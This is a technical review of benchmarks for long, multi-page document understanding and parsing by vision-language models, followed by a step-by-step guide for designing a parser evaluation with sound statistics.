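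Each chart is drawn in the report, and its data is also stored in a hidden record. The program takes the correct answers from this record, so nobody has to read values off the charts. Of the 1,788 questions, a third concern a single chart, a third require a chart and a passage from different sections, and a third combine two to four pieces of evidence. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 questions and rejected four.

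The abstract reports a sharp decline with document length, but the analysis compares scores only by difficulty, position and type of question. The reports are also poorly suited to a comparison by length, because they range from 24 to 91 pages but only from about 17,000 to 25,000 words. A longer report mostly spreads a similar amount of text over more pages.

To test whether position matters, Verma and colleagues divided the charts in each report into an early, middle and late third. Average accuracy on chart questions across eight models was 53% in the early third, 47% in the middle and 50% in the late third. Five of the eight models did worst in the middle. Qwen3.5-VL-122B had the largest drop, from 82.0% to 63.5%, while InternVL3-78B stayed between 45% and 46% throughout.

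These differences may not come from position alone, because each third contains different questions and the middle ones may be harder. Placing the same chart early in one copy of a report and in the middle of another would isolate the effect of position. With about 200 questions per third, gaps of a few points could also be due to chance.

Verma and colleagues also say that precise chart reading collapses in long documents. GPT-4o has a published score of 85.7 on ChartQA, a test of isolated charts, but got only 45.7% of SynthDocBench's chart questions right. In one case, a chart labeled two segments 26% and 74%, and GPT-4o answered 43%, which does not appear in the chart. But SynthDocBench includes unusual chart types, such as dumbbell plots, and Verma and colleagues did not test the models on its charts alone, so the models might misread many of these charts even without the other 50 pages.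 Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on chart questions, with 75.9% correct, than on questions that combine a chart with text from elsewhere, with 62.8% correct.

### Five pages in one image

Verma and colleagues stacked five report pages in each image to stay within every service's limits, which could have lowered the scores. At their resolution, a letter-size page is 1,584 pixels high, so a strip of five is about 7,900. If a service shrank the strip to 2,000 pixels high before the model received it, each page would be only 400 pixels high, or about 8 pixels per line for a page with 50 lines, and small chart labels would be unreadable.

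Verma and colleagues tested other strip sizes on three of the models. The table shows the percentage of questions that each answered correctly.

| Pages per strip | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 | 79.2 | 35.4 | 31.2 |

Gemini's score more than doubles as the strips get longer, and the other two scores change little. If packing pages together made them illegible, scores should be highest with one page per image. But the number of images also changes, from about 51 per report to six. Verma and colleagues explain that sending pages singly spreads the report over many turns of the conversation, which may have lowered Gemini's score more than sharper images raised it.

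The strip size also affects the comparison between models. With five pages per strip, Gemini leads GPT-4o by 34 points, but with one page per strip, the two are level. SynthDocBench's ranking therefore partly reflects how well each model handles tall images.

The strip test did not include Qwen3-VL-235B, InternVL3-78B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so illegible text could still explain their scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only 1.5% of the questions that ask for a value from a chart, but 39.7% of the questions about trends. Blurred charts could produce this gap, because a line's direction can be visible even when its labels are unreadable. Guessing could also contribute, since trends are easier to guess than exact values.

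Another experiment suggests that GPT-4o had trouble with the images, even though the strip size made little difference. Verma and colleagues instead gave it text extracted from the PDFs, cut off after 60,000 characters, roughly half of a typical report. Its accuracy on questions that combine several pieces of evidence rose from 36.0% to 79.8%, though the text run excludes 263 questions, across all types, because of parsing failures. GPT-4o could evidently combine the facts once it had them as text. Its accuracy on chart questions fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, because many of the values appear only in the drawings.

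The prompt asked for two to four sentences, and for the reply "Not found in the document." when the answer was missing. Removing this prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score from 31.4 to 42.2, a larger gain than any change in strip size produced.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) measures the effect of a similar instruction on MMLongBench-Doc. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "Not answerable" if the evidence did not contain the answer, it declined 74.6% of the unanswerable questions, up from 45.5%. But on the answerable questions, the share it declined also rose, from 6.2% to 27.7%, and its accuracy fell from 52.5% to 41.4%.

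### Finding the right page and reading it

A wrong answer may mean that the model never found the relevant page, or that it found the page and misread it. Testers can separate the two by asking the same questions again with only the pages that contain the evidence. The share of wrong answers then splits into two parts:

$$1-A_{\text{many}}=(A_{\text{evidence}}-A_{\text{many}})+(1-A_{\text{evidence}})$$

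A model's errors on a long document have two parts. The first is the accuracy it loses when it receives many pages instead of the evidence pages alone. The second consists of the errors that remain with only the evidence pages, when the model has nothing to search for.

In *AVIR*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, on MP-DocVQA, a multi-page extension of DocVQA in which the answer is usually on one page. For documents of one or two pages, the models did about as well with the whole document as with only the correct page. Beyond three pages, both did clearly worse with the whole document, and InternVL3-2B declined especially steeply beyond eight.

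Ma and colleagues had found that supplying only the evidence pages raises accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc but leaves many errors. *Locating Failure* measures both the gain and the remaining errors. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 54.4% of the answerable questions correctly with the evidence pages alone. The experiment then added up to 18 other pages from the same document, starting with those that a search model ranked as most relevant. With all 18, accuracy fell to 43.2%. The added pages therefore account for 11.2 points of the 56.8% error rate. The other 45.6 points were present without them, so by this measure, most of the model's errors were not failures to find the page.

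The first three added pages caused more than half of the drop in accuracy, lowering it by 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.8). Added pages lowered accuracy even when they did not resemble the question. In a separate run, adding the three pages that the search model ranked lowest cut accuracy from 54.7% to 49.4%, and adding the three it ranked highest cut it to 48.4%. These drops are net of some gains. Adding the three highest-ranked pages turned 13.3% of the answers from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right.

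Leaving out a page that the question needs is much worse. On questions with evidence on several pages, removing one of those pages lowered accuracy from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5%. A system that searches for pages first therefore has to balance missing evidence against distraction. Li and colleagues measured this balance on SlideVQA, a set of questions about 20-page slide decks, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer from the pages that a small search model ranked highest:

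| Pages supplied | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 58.3 |
| 8 | 57.2 |
| All 20 | 56.6 |
| AVIR (2.9 on average) | 60.3 |

For documents of four or more pages, AVIR uses search scores to separate relevant pages from irrelevant ones, then gives at most eight relevant pages to the model that answers the question. This works well when the answer is in one or two places. But it cannot reliably answer "Which pages show graphs?", because the model never receives most of the document. On the MP-DocVQA test set, AVIR scores 84.6, only half a point higher than supplying the whole document (84.1).

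Some reading errors come from low resolution. When Qwen3-VL-8B received only images of the evidence pages, increasing the tokens per page from 285 to 744 raised its accuracy on table questions from 25.3% to 42.4%. When it also received a parser's text, its accuracy was 48.8% at both resolutions, since it could take the numbers from the text.

A question-answering score can hide a parser's mistakes. In one example from *Locating Failure*, a guidebook lists 13 market areas, numbered 14 to 26, with a code beside each. Two parsers flattened the list, and Qwen3-VL-8B then gave the last number, 26, as the number of areas. It answered correctly when given the page image along with one of these faulty transcriptions.

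Across all questions on born-digital documents, accuracy ranged from 26.6% to 42.3% depending on which of three parsers supplied the text. When page images were added, the range narrowed to 46.0% to 50.2%. A developer whose product gives the model both text and images might therefore worry less about parser errors, but the scores with images would mislead someone building a search index that stores only text.

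Models also have difficulty combining evidence, even when they are given the pages that contain it. Qwen3-VL-2B correctly answered 51.0% of questions with a single source of evidence and 29.0% of those with several, a gap of 22.0 points. Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher on both, at 74.4% and 49.9%, but its gap was 24.5 points. Some gap would remain even if models combined facts perfectly, because questions with several sources require them to read more facts correctly. If the 32B model read each of two independent facts with 74.4% accuracy, it would get both right only 55% of the time.

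### Where the answers go wrong

Even when a model is given the right pages, its final answer does not show whether it misread a number or miscalculated. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore ask models to show their work in four stages. For each of 1,124 questions about documents that average 51 pages, the model lists the pages it used, draws boxes around the relevant regions, writes down the facts it found there and gives an answer. Human annotators produced the correct version of each stage.

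Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 78.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 76.0%. Qwen3-VL-235B reached 51.4% and Qwen3-VL-8B 34.1%. Smaller models often failed at the first stage. Qwen3-VL-8B listed only 32% of the pages with evidence, compared with 77% for Qwen3-VL-235B and 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Feng and colleagues then gave four of the models the correct results of one stage after another. The evidence pages raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy by 11.6 points but Claude Sonnet 4.6's by only 4.1, which fits the difference in how well the two models found pages. Descriptions of the correct regions added little. The written facts helped most, bringing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0% and Ministral3-8B, which had started at about 36%, to 78.6%.

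This gives a rough breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors. The model answered about 70% of the questions correctly by itself. Of the missing 30 points, finding the pages accounts for about 4, regions and facts for 18, and other errors for 8. The 18 points probably overstate how often the model misread something. The supplied facts include only what the question needs, so the model no longer has to decide what is relevant, and for a simple lookup the supplied fact is the answer.

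A manual review of nearly 200 wrong answers from the same four models gives more detail. Feng and colleagues assigned each error to the stage where the evidence first went wrong, and to one of seven types:

| Stage | Most common types of error |
|---|---|
| Pages | Missing or wrong evidence location (56.1%) |
| Regions | Missing or wrong evidence location (32.7%), misreading (30.8%) |
| Facts | Misreading of tables, charts or text (76.5%) |
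| Final answer | Misunderstood question (30.3%), faulty reasoning or calculation (27.3%) |

The percentages are shares of the errors within each stage, so they do not show which stage failed most often.

Accuracy also fell when the evidence pages were far apart or formed several separate clusters. It did not clearly depend on whether the evidence came early or late in the document, whereas Verma and colleagues report lower accuracy for evidence in the middle. Questions with scattered evidence may be harder in other ways, for example because they ask for more facts, so distance may not be the only cause.

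A correct answer did not guarantee that the model had used the right evidence. GPT-5.4 gave complete and correct evidence for only 29% of its correct answers, the highest share of any model. For 19%, all of its evidence was unreliable. Some of the other answers were probably well founded but had poorly drawn boxes around the evidence, because the models had difficulty marking regions precisely.

Scoring errors can also look like model errors. Feng and colleagues applied MMLongBench-Doc's scoring method to 150 answers from their own benchmark, and it matched human judgments on 80% of them. Language models that compared each answer directly with the reference matched human judgments on 96% to 97%. The older method, which applies fixed rules to a shortened answer, works less well for long explanations. Small differences between models on MMLongBench-Doc may therefore reflect how they phrase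 their answers.

### Moving the page breaks

None of these experiments isolates the effect of page breaks, because documents with more breaks also have more pages and more content. Nguyen and Loy kept the content the same and moved the breaks. They cut every page of MMLongBench-Doc and of LongDocURL, a similar benchmark with 2,325 questions, into two half-pages in two ways:

- One version cuts through a band of white space near the middle of the page, between paragraphs or tables.
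- The other cuts between two rows of a table or, if there is no table, between two lines of a paragraph.

Both versions have twice as many pages as the original and contain the same pixels. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, of the same model after fine-tuning on document questions, and of a fine-tuned version with Nguyen and Loy's DocSEAM module.

| Benchmark and model | Original pages | Cut between blocks | Cut through blocks |
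|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.1 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, fine-tuned | 44.5 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| MMLongBench-Doc, DocSEAM | 58.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| LongDocURL, Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 48.4 |
| LongDocURL, fine-tuned | 42.8 | 41.5 | 39.9 |
| LongDocURL, DocSEAM | 62.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

On MMLongBench-Doc, Qwen3.5-9B lost 3.3 points when the number of pages doubled and another 1.3 when the cuts went through paragraphs and tables. On LongDocURL, it lost 3.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. Doubling the number of pages lowered the score more than cutting through the content did on both benchmarks.

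Part of the first loss may come from the questions, which Nguyen and Loy left unchanged even though some refer to pages by number. One MMLongBench-Doc question, used as an example in *Locating Failure*, refers to "the chart on page 14", which is on the 27th or 28th image after the split. Cuts through white space can also separate a heading from its text or a chart from the paragraph that explains it. Both problems would lower the score even if the model handled longer inputs perfectly.

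The second loss is a cleaner measure of the effect of broken paragraphs and tables, because both versions have the same number of pages, but it is small. If one answer in ten changed between the two versions, the difference on MMLongBench-Doc's 1,082 questions would have a standard error of about one point, so the 1.3-point loss could be chance. On LongDocURL, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, so the 2.3-point loss is less likely to be chance. All the models in the table also lost accuracy on both benchmarks.

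An average loss of one or two points can still mean a large loss on the questions that depend on a broken passage. Most questions probably don't depend on one. If only one in ten did, and the others lost nothing, an overall loss of 1.3 points would mean a loss of 13 points on those questions. Nguyen and Loy do not report separate results for questions whose evidence was split by a cut.

### Exchanging information between neighbouring pages

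Like most models of its kind, Qwen3.5-9B processes each page image separately before it processes the question. Its vision encoder divides a page into small patches and turns them into tokens. At this stage, patches influence only other patches on the same page, so the model encodes the last row of the sales table on page 4 without any information about the rows on page 5. The language model then receives the tokens from all pages together and has to connect the two parts of the table.

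DocSEAM adds a small module between the vision encoder and the language model. If *Z*ₚ stands for the tokens of page *p*, the module replaces them with a new set of the same size:

$$E_p=\mathrm{DocSEAM}(Z_{p-1},Z_p,Z_{p+1})$$

Each token on a page can now take in information from the page before and the page after. These two neighbours cannot exchange information with each other directly, only through the page between them. The module also learns which parts of a page are worth connecting. Every token has gates that control how much it sends to and receives from each neighbouring page. For a token *i* that receives from a token *j* on another page, the attention weight is proportional to

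$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\sigma(r_i)\,\sigma(s_j)$$

The first factor is the usual measure of how well two tokens match. The other two are the receiving and sending gates, each between 0 and 1. A strong connection requires both gates to be open, because if the sending gate is 0.9 but the receiving gate is 0.1, their product is 0.09. The gates for the next page were about three times as open at the bottom of a page as at the top, and those for the previous page showed the reverse.

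Nguyen and Loy took passages from the documents in MPDocBench-Parse and asked models which pages they were on. Qwen3.5-9B named the right page for 86.0% of the passages that fit on one page, but correctly named both pages for only 50.2% of those that ran across a page break. Naming two pages is harder than naming one, but if the model found each page independently with 86% accuracy, it would still name both correctly 74% of the time, so page breaks seem to cause additional errors.

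With DocSEAM, the model located 85.8% of the passages across pages and 94.2% of those within a page. Its training included 12,000 examples of cross-page search, so the comparison with the original Qwen3.5-9B partly reflects practice at this task. The model fine-tuned on the same data without DocSEAM located only 65.0% and 70.0%, respectively.

However, that fine-tuned model is a weak baseline. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's MMLongBench-Doc score from 57.1 to 44.5, which Nguyen and Loy attribute to training on short answers. DocSEAM scores 13.8 points higher than the fine-tuned model but only 1.2 points higher than the original.

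On LongDocURL, DocSEAM's advantage over the original model is larger, and it depends on where the evidence is:

| Evidence | Qwen3.5-9B | DocSEAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one page | 57.5 | 63.0 | 5.5 |
| On two neighbouring pages | 58.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| Only on pages that are not neighbours | 48.8 | 54.7 | 5.9 |

The improvement is largest on questions with evidence on two neighbouring pages, as expected from a better connection between those pages. But scores on single-page questions also rose by 5.5 points, which suggests that about half of the improvement has another cause, such as the additional training.

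The results on MPDocBench-Parse have a similar problem. DocSEAM raised the overall score from 55.2 to 65.6 and lowered the error on truncated text from 0.341 to 0.172. But the starting score of 55.2, again from the fine-tuned model, is lower than any score in Zhou and colleagues' original test. The error of 0.172 also does not prove that the model joins paragraphs across pages, since FireRed-OCR reaches 0.178 with no sign of joining them.

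## How to design an evaluation that covers multi-page failures

Suppose an investment firm must choose a parser to convert the annual reports of several hundred companies, averaging 60 pages each, into a database of figures and a searchable index. It can design a suitable test in eight steps, most of which take far less work than transcribing the reports in full.

### Step 1: List the errors that would do harm

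The firm starts by considering how it will use the output, because an error can be harmless in one product and serious in another. *ParseBench-2* counts a word that keeps its line-break hyphen, such as "informa- tion", as harmless, but a keyword search for "information" would miss it. *ParseBench-2* also rates a heading one level too deep as a minor error, but in an annual report a heading may be the only sign that a balance sheet belongs to the parent company rather than the whole group.

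*ParseBench-2*, which LlamaIndex released in November 2026, turns such judgments into scores. Its developers sorted errors into levels of severity and decided how far each level should lower the score of an otherwise correct page:

| Severity | Example | Required drop (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A wrong amount | At least 10 |
| Major | A missing value that leaves a visible gap | At least 5 |
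| Minor | A typo | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | A table in Markdown instead of HTML | None |

They then introduced one error at a time into correct outputs and checked whether the score fell as required. Where it didn't, coding agents revised the metric and people reviewed the changes. For instance, changing 35 to 3.5 lowered the score by at least ten points in only 56% of 45 tables before a revision and in 98% after it.

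For most tasks, a page's final score is the lower of two numbers:

$$S=\min(m,c)$$

Here *m* measures how much of the content the parser recovered, and *c* starts at 1 and falls with each detected error, depending on its severity. Recovering the rest of a long page therefore cannot make up for a wrong amount. On one page, Mistral's parser invented a table of percentages. An older metric gave 98.6 both to this output and to one without the invented table. The new metric gives them 58.7 and 100, respectively.

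LlamaIndex set the severity levels by its own judgment, and it sells LlamaParse, versions of which rank first, second and fourth on the benchmark. The developers also tested how well the metrics follow the policy on the same kinds of errors they used to tune them, so agreement may be lower for other errors.

Each of the 4,317 pages is a separate test case, so the benchmark cannot detect a table broken at a page boundary. But the firm can use the same method by introducing one multi-page error into a correct 60-page output and checking whether its metric changes enough. TEDS would fail this check on the regional cost table discussed earlier, where leaving the South cell unrestored separates 15 million from its region but lowers the score by only eight points.

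This step takes some staff time and no annotation.

### Step 2: Build a coverage table

Next, the firm makes a table with the errors in rows and the available tests in columns. Each cell shows how many of the test's items could reveal the error. If the number is zero, a parser could make that error every time without losing a point on that test.

| Error | Severity for the firm | OmniDocBench v1.6 | MPDocBench-Parse | CrossTabBench |
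|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number in a table | Critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table left in pieces at a page break | Critical | Empty | 91 tables | 491 page pairs |
| Two complete tables joined across a break | Critical | Empty | Indirectly | 399 page pairs |
| Cell cut by a break and not rejoined | Major | Empty | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Paragraph left in pieces at a page break | Major | Empty | About 429 links | Empty |
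| Two complete paragraphs joined across a break | Critical | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Heading on the wrong level | Critical | Empty | 433 documents | Empty |
| Pages missing after page 30 | Critical | Empty | Empty | Empty |

"Indirectly" means that the error lowers a broader score but is not counted separately. The row for missing pages is empty even though long-document benchmarks exist. Documents in MPDocBench-Parse have at most about 30 pages and those in MarathonDocBench have at least 103, so neither benchmark contains a 60-page report.

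The firm should fill in the table by checking the test items rather than relying on a benchmark's description. For example, Zhang and colleagues say that ParseBench's table test measures continuity across pages, but its items are single pages.

Some rows may need dividing. *MinerU-Popo* distinguishes several kinds of cut cell, including an unfinished phrase and a number or date split in two. In a database of figures, a split number is a more serious error than a split label because it can be recorded as a wrong value.

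Filling in the table takes a few days of reading, but it can reduce annotation work because the firm doesn't need new items for errors that an existing benchmark covers well.

### Step 3: Run the system as the firm will use it

The test should run every program the firm plans to use, including any that joins pages or cleans up the output. The table-merging step in *MinerU2.5-Pro*, for instance, doesn't affect its OmniDocBench score but could determine whether the firm's database contains complete tables.

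The run protocol can change a model's score substantially. Baidu's team reported a truncated-table score of 67.18 for Qwen3.8-Max on MPDocBench-Parse, while *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* gives 89.57 for the same model and task. In the latter run, the model first parsed each page, then received neighbouring pages in pairs with instructions to rebuild any table that continued across them. A developer who saw only the lower score might have rejected the model for a problem that a second prompt largely fixes.

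The firm should therefore publish, or at least record, the model version and date, the number of pages per call, image resolution, prompts, output limit and post-processing. Verma and colleagues report most of these details for SynthDocBench: 144 dots per inch, at most 120 pages, five pages per image and a temperature of 0. Failed requests and unreadable outputs should count as errors, since the firm's users would experience them that way.

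Keeping such a record takes little work, but repeating the test when a vendor updates its model takes more. If the firm saves the raw outputs, it can at least change the scoring later without running the parsers again.

### Step 4: Count correct, missed and false merges

Annotators record whether a paragraph or table continues across each page break. A script then searches the output for the last few words before the break and the first few after it, and checks whether they are in the same paragraph or table. This doesn't require transcribing the pages.

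The firm should report correct, missed and false merges separately. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* gives precision and recall for several systems on the 890 page pairs of CrossTabBench. The table shows the counts derived from those figures, along with each system's truncated-table score on MPDocBench-Parse.

| System | Correct merges | Missed merges | False merges | Truncated-table score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
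| OvisOCR3 | 481 | 10 | 19 | 92.04 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 487 | 4 | 53 | 89.57 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 212 | 279 | 14 | 91.44 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 137 | 354 | 15 | 83.39 |

MinerU2.5-Pro is within a point of OvisOCR3 on MPDocBench-Parse but misses more than half of the merges on CrossTabBench, possibly because CrossTabBench includes tables that continue sideways on the next page, which rules that look for matching columns could miss. Annual reports sometimes spread a wide table over two facing pages, so the firm should include some of these tables in its evaluation. Alibaba developed CrossTabBench and also makes OvisOCR3 and the Qwen models.

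The best system for the firm depends partly on how often each situation occurs. Suppose reports average 2.3 split tables and ten places where one complete table follows another across a page break. At the rates in the table, MinerU2.5-Pro would miss 1.3 merges per report and make 0.4 false ones. Qwen3.8-Max would miss almost none but make 1.3 false ones, which could put one year's figures under another year's heading.

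A test can catch wrongly merged tables only if it includes neighbouring tables that should stay separate. *LingDT-VL-OCR* evaluates merging on 472 tables that all cross a page break, so a program that merged every pair of neighbouring tables would make no wrong decisions.

Labels can also be wrong. *RICoT* (2026) tests models on a similar problem, dividing a stream of scanned pages into separate documents. The prompted models find at least 95.5% of document starts, but their precision is only 73% to 87%, so most of their errors are extra boundaries. A review of one model's extra boundaries found that some correctly separated documents that the labels had merged, such as two funding records in one file. The firm should have someone check a sample of false merges before attributing them to the parser.

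If the firm also reports a similarity score such as TEDS, it should report alongside it the score of a parser that merges nothing, which can exceed 60 on split tables. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* avoids this problem on CrossTabBench by giving a split table zero unless the parser correctly decides to merge it.

### Step 5: Report results by task and length before any average

On the annual reports in MPDocBench-Parse, Zhou and colleagues give the following scores for two parsers:

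| Parser | Tables | Headings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 90.72 | 32.82 | 80.12 |
| Dolphin-v2 | 87.62 | 52.99 | 75.81 |

MinerU2.5 has the better overall score and would suit a database of figures. Dolphin-v2's 20-point lead on headings could matter more for an index that returns whole sections. The benchmark has only about 29 annual reports, so the firm should use these scores as a guide to what it needs to measure.

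The firm should also group its reports by length and compare results on the same tasks across groups, since longer reports are more likely to contain a split table. Within each report, it can plot errors by page number. If a parser reaches an output limit at page 45, the plot will show a sudden loss there, whereas an average over the report would look like slightly worse reading throughout.

These breakdowns require no further annotation, but smaller groups give less certain results. An 80% success rate measured on 100 split tables has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

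### Step 6: Include enough rare events

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for this kind of test. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* independent yes-or-no cases, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MPDocBench-Parse has 118 table links, so the margin is ±9 points for a rate near 50%. Those links form only 99 tables, so the margin for whole tables would be ±10. Reducing it to ±5 takes 385 cases. For scores such as TEDS, which can take any value from 0 to 100, the margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*n*.

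The firm can use the break rates in MPDocBench-Parse to estimate how many reports it needs. At those rates, a 60-page report has about 2.3 table breaks and 9 paragraph breaks, so 130 reports would have about 300 table breaks and 1,170 paragraph breaks. Annual reports contain many tables, so the number of table breaks may be higher. The table shows a possible plan that uses three split paragraphs from each report.

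| Measurement | Cases | Assumed result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split tables merged | 300 | 80% | ±4.5 points |
| Complete tables wrongly joined | 300 | 5% | ±2.5 points |
| Split paragraphs joined | 390 | 80% | ±4.0 points |
| Complete paragraphs wrongly joined | 390 | 5% | ±2.2 points |
| Heading trees (TEDS) | 130 | Standard deviation of 20 | ±3.4 points |
| Reports with missing pages | 130 | None found | True rate probably below 2.3% |

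If the 130 reports contain fewer than 300 pairs of complete tables separated by a page break, the firm can take more pairs from other reports.

These margins are too narrow if the breaks in one report resemble each other. A parser that fails on one split table in a report may well fail on the next, which has the same design. For *m* cases per report whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

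$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the 390 split paragraphs provide as much information as 244 independent ones. Annotating all 1,170 would raise that number only to 344, so the firm learns more by adding reports than by adding breaks from the same reports. It should also use only one report per company. For the 300 split tables, the same correlation widens the margin of error from ±4.5 to about ±5.3 points.

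This correction is often large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping and 0.44 without it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Verma and colleagues report margins of at most ±2.3 points for SynthDocBench, as expected for 1,788 independent questions. But the questions cover only 200 reports, with about nine questions per report. If results for questions about the same report had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about ±4.2 points.

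Multi-page tests are noisier than page tests because they have fewer independent cases, but running all the parsers on the same reports recovers some precision. Suppose parser A merges 80% of the 300 split tables and parser B merges 70%. A succeeds where B fails on 15% of the tables, and B succeeds where A fails on 5%. If *d* is the share of tables on which they differ and Δ is the gap between their success rates, the standard error of the gap is

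$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.20-0.01}{300}}\approx 0.025$$

The 95% margin of error for the ten-point gap is thus ±4.9 points. It would be ±6.9 points if the firm tested each parser on a different set of 300 tables.

Comparing many parsers also risks finding differences that don't exist. Ten parsers form 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that corrects for this and calculates how many cases a test needs to detect a given gap.

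The parsing itself is cheap. The ten highest-scoring systems in *ParseBench-2* cost between 0.4 and 6.5 cents per page, so one run over all 7,800 pages would cost between about $30 and $510.

Annotation takes far more work. Zhou and colleagues needed 25 annotators, and three reviewers at each of two stages, for fewer than half as many pages. The firm can avoid most of this work by annotating only what it scores. Checking all 7,670 boundaries at 15 seconds each would take 32 hours. Rebuilding 300 tables at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours, and marking the headings at half an hour per report would take 65. Transcribing every page at ten minutes each would take 1,300 hours. These times are guesses, but the savings would be large even if the guesses were off by a factor of two.

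The firm can also have a model draft the annotations for people to correct, as Zhang and colleagues did, but it should use one that is not being tested, so that no parser benefits from its own drafts.

### Step 7: Change one factor at a time

Matched runs on the same reports can separate the possible causes of a low score:

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| The same run twice | Random variation |
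| Whole reports and ten-page chunks | The effect of more pages per call |
| Original breaks and breaks moved into white space | The effect of cutting through content |
| Straight and tilted scans | Sensitivity to scan quality |

Each comparison requires at least one more run over the reports but almost no annotation. The firm can leave out any that don't matter for its use. If all its reports are digital files, for example, it doesn't need to test tilted scans.

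Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* (November 2026) applies the tilt comparison to benchmarks. Reducto, which sells a parser, ran eight parsers on up to 500 pages from each of 12 public benchmarks, then reran them on the same pages tilted by 2 to 4 degrees. This tilt is common in phone photos and photocopies and leaves the text easy to read. With the benchmarks' own scoring, the median score fell by only 2.2%, but first place changed on six of the 12.

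Reducto also points out that on nine benchmarks, the winner's original lead was smaller than the median loss from tilting. The six changes of first place are better evidence that rankings are unstable, since the order would stay the same if every parser lost equally. But Reducto describes no repeat run on the straight pages, so some of these changes could be random variation in the outputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks for such variation by comparing two samples from the same model.

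The scoring method also affected the result. When Reducto rescored the outputs with its own judge, a language model that compares them with the page image, first place changed on only two benchmarks. Reducto acknowledges that its parser wins most comparisons under this judge, and has published the code, outputs and verdicts for others to check.

LlamaIndex and Reducto each criticise the other's scoring. LlamaIndex tested Reducto's judging prompt with Claude Haiku 5.5 on pairs of flawed outputs, and Haiku chose the output with the worse error 29% of the time. Reducto found a table that scored zero on *ParseBench-2* although the parser had preserved every number. The parser had put the standard errors in the same cells as the coefficients instead of on separate rows. Reducto's parser ranks sixth on LlamaIndex's benchmark. Both companies have an interest in the outcome, so the firm should read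 some of the low-scoring outputs before it trusts either ranking.

### Real and artificial reports

The firm could also generate artificial reports, in which it controls where every break falls and knows the correct output. Verma and colleagues describe this as trading some realism for results that are easier to interpret. But parsers may behave differently on real reports, which have inconsistent headers, poor scans and tables that a program would not generate.

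*SciDocBench* (2026) uses real tables and generated text to test a related task, combining tables from different scientific papers. A program splits a real table into two overlapping parts, so the correct merged table is known. A language model then writes new text around the parts but may not change any value.

The firm could do something similar with page breaks. It could take 100 tables from real annual reports and typeset each one in four versions, either with or without a repeated header, and with the break either between rows or through a row. Comparing the versions would show which kind of break causes a parser to fail. The 400 versions would not count as 400 independent cases, since they come from only 100 tables.

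The firm needs the 130 real reports to estimate how often a parser will fail in practice, because the firm itself chooses how common each kind of artificial break is. The real reports also provide a check on the artificial pages. If a parser merges 95% of the artificial tables with repeated headers but only 70% of the real ones, the artificial pages are probably missing something that makes real pages difficult.

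### Step 8: Keep component tests to locate causes

Component tests help explain a low score on whole documents. For example, the parser in *LingDT-VL-OCR* has a TEDS of 93.2 on tables alone and 91.34 on full pages. The paper attributes the difference to layout errors and problems matching the output with the correct answer. That difference is small, so most of the points lost on full pages probably come from reading the tables themselves.

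Scoring a whole-document test in stages can provide similar information. On CrossTabBench, MinerU2.5-Pro averages 41.02 for rebuilt tables, with each missed merge scored as zero. It detected 43.18% of the split tables, so the tables it merged average about 95. Its main weakness is recognising that a table continues, although the tables it recognised may also have been easier.

The firm can get most of its component tests from existing benchmarks, such as OmniDocBench for reading single pages. It has to build its own test of the merging step, but this needs only correct transcriptions of the pages on either side of a few dozen page breaks. If merging works on these transcriptions but fails on the parser's own output, the firm needs a parser that reads pages more accurately. If merging fails on both, the firm might be able to solve the problem by changing the merging step and keeping the parser.
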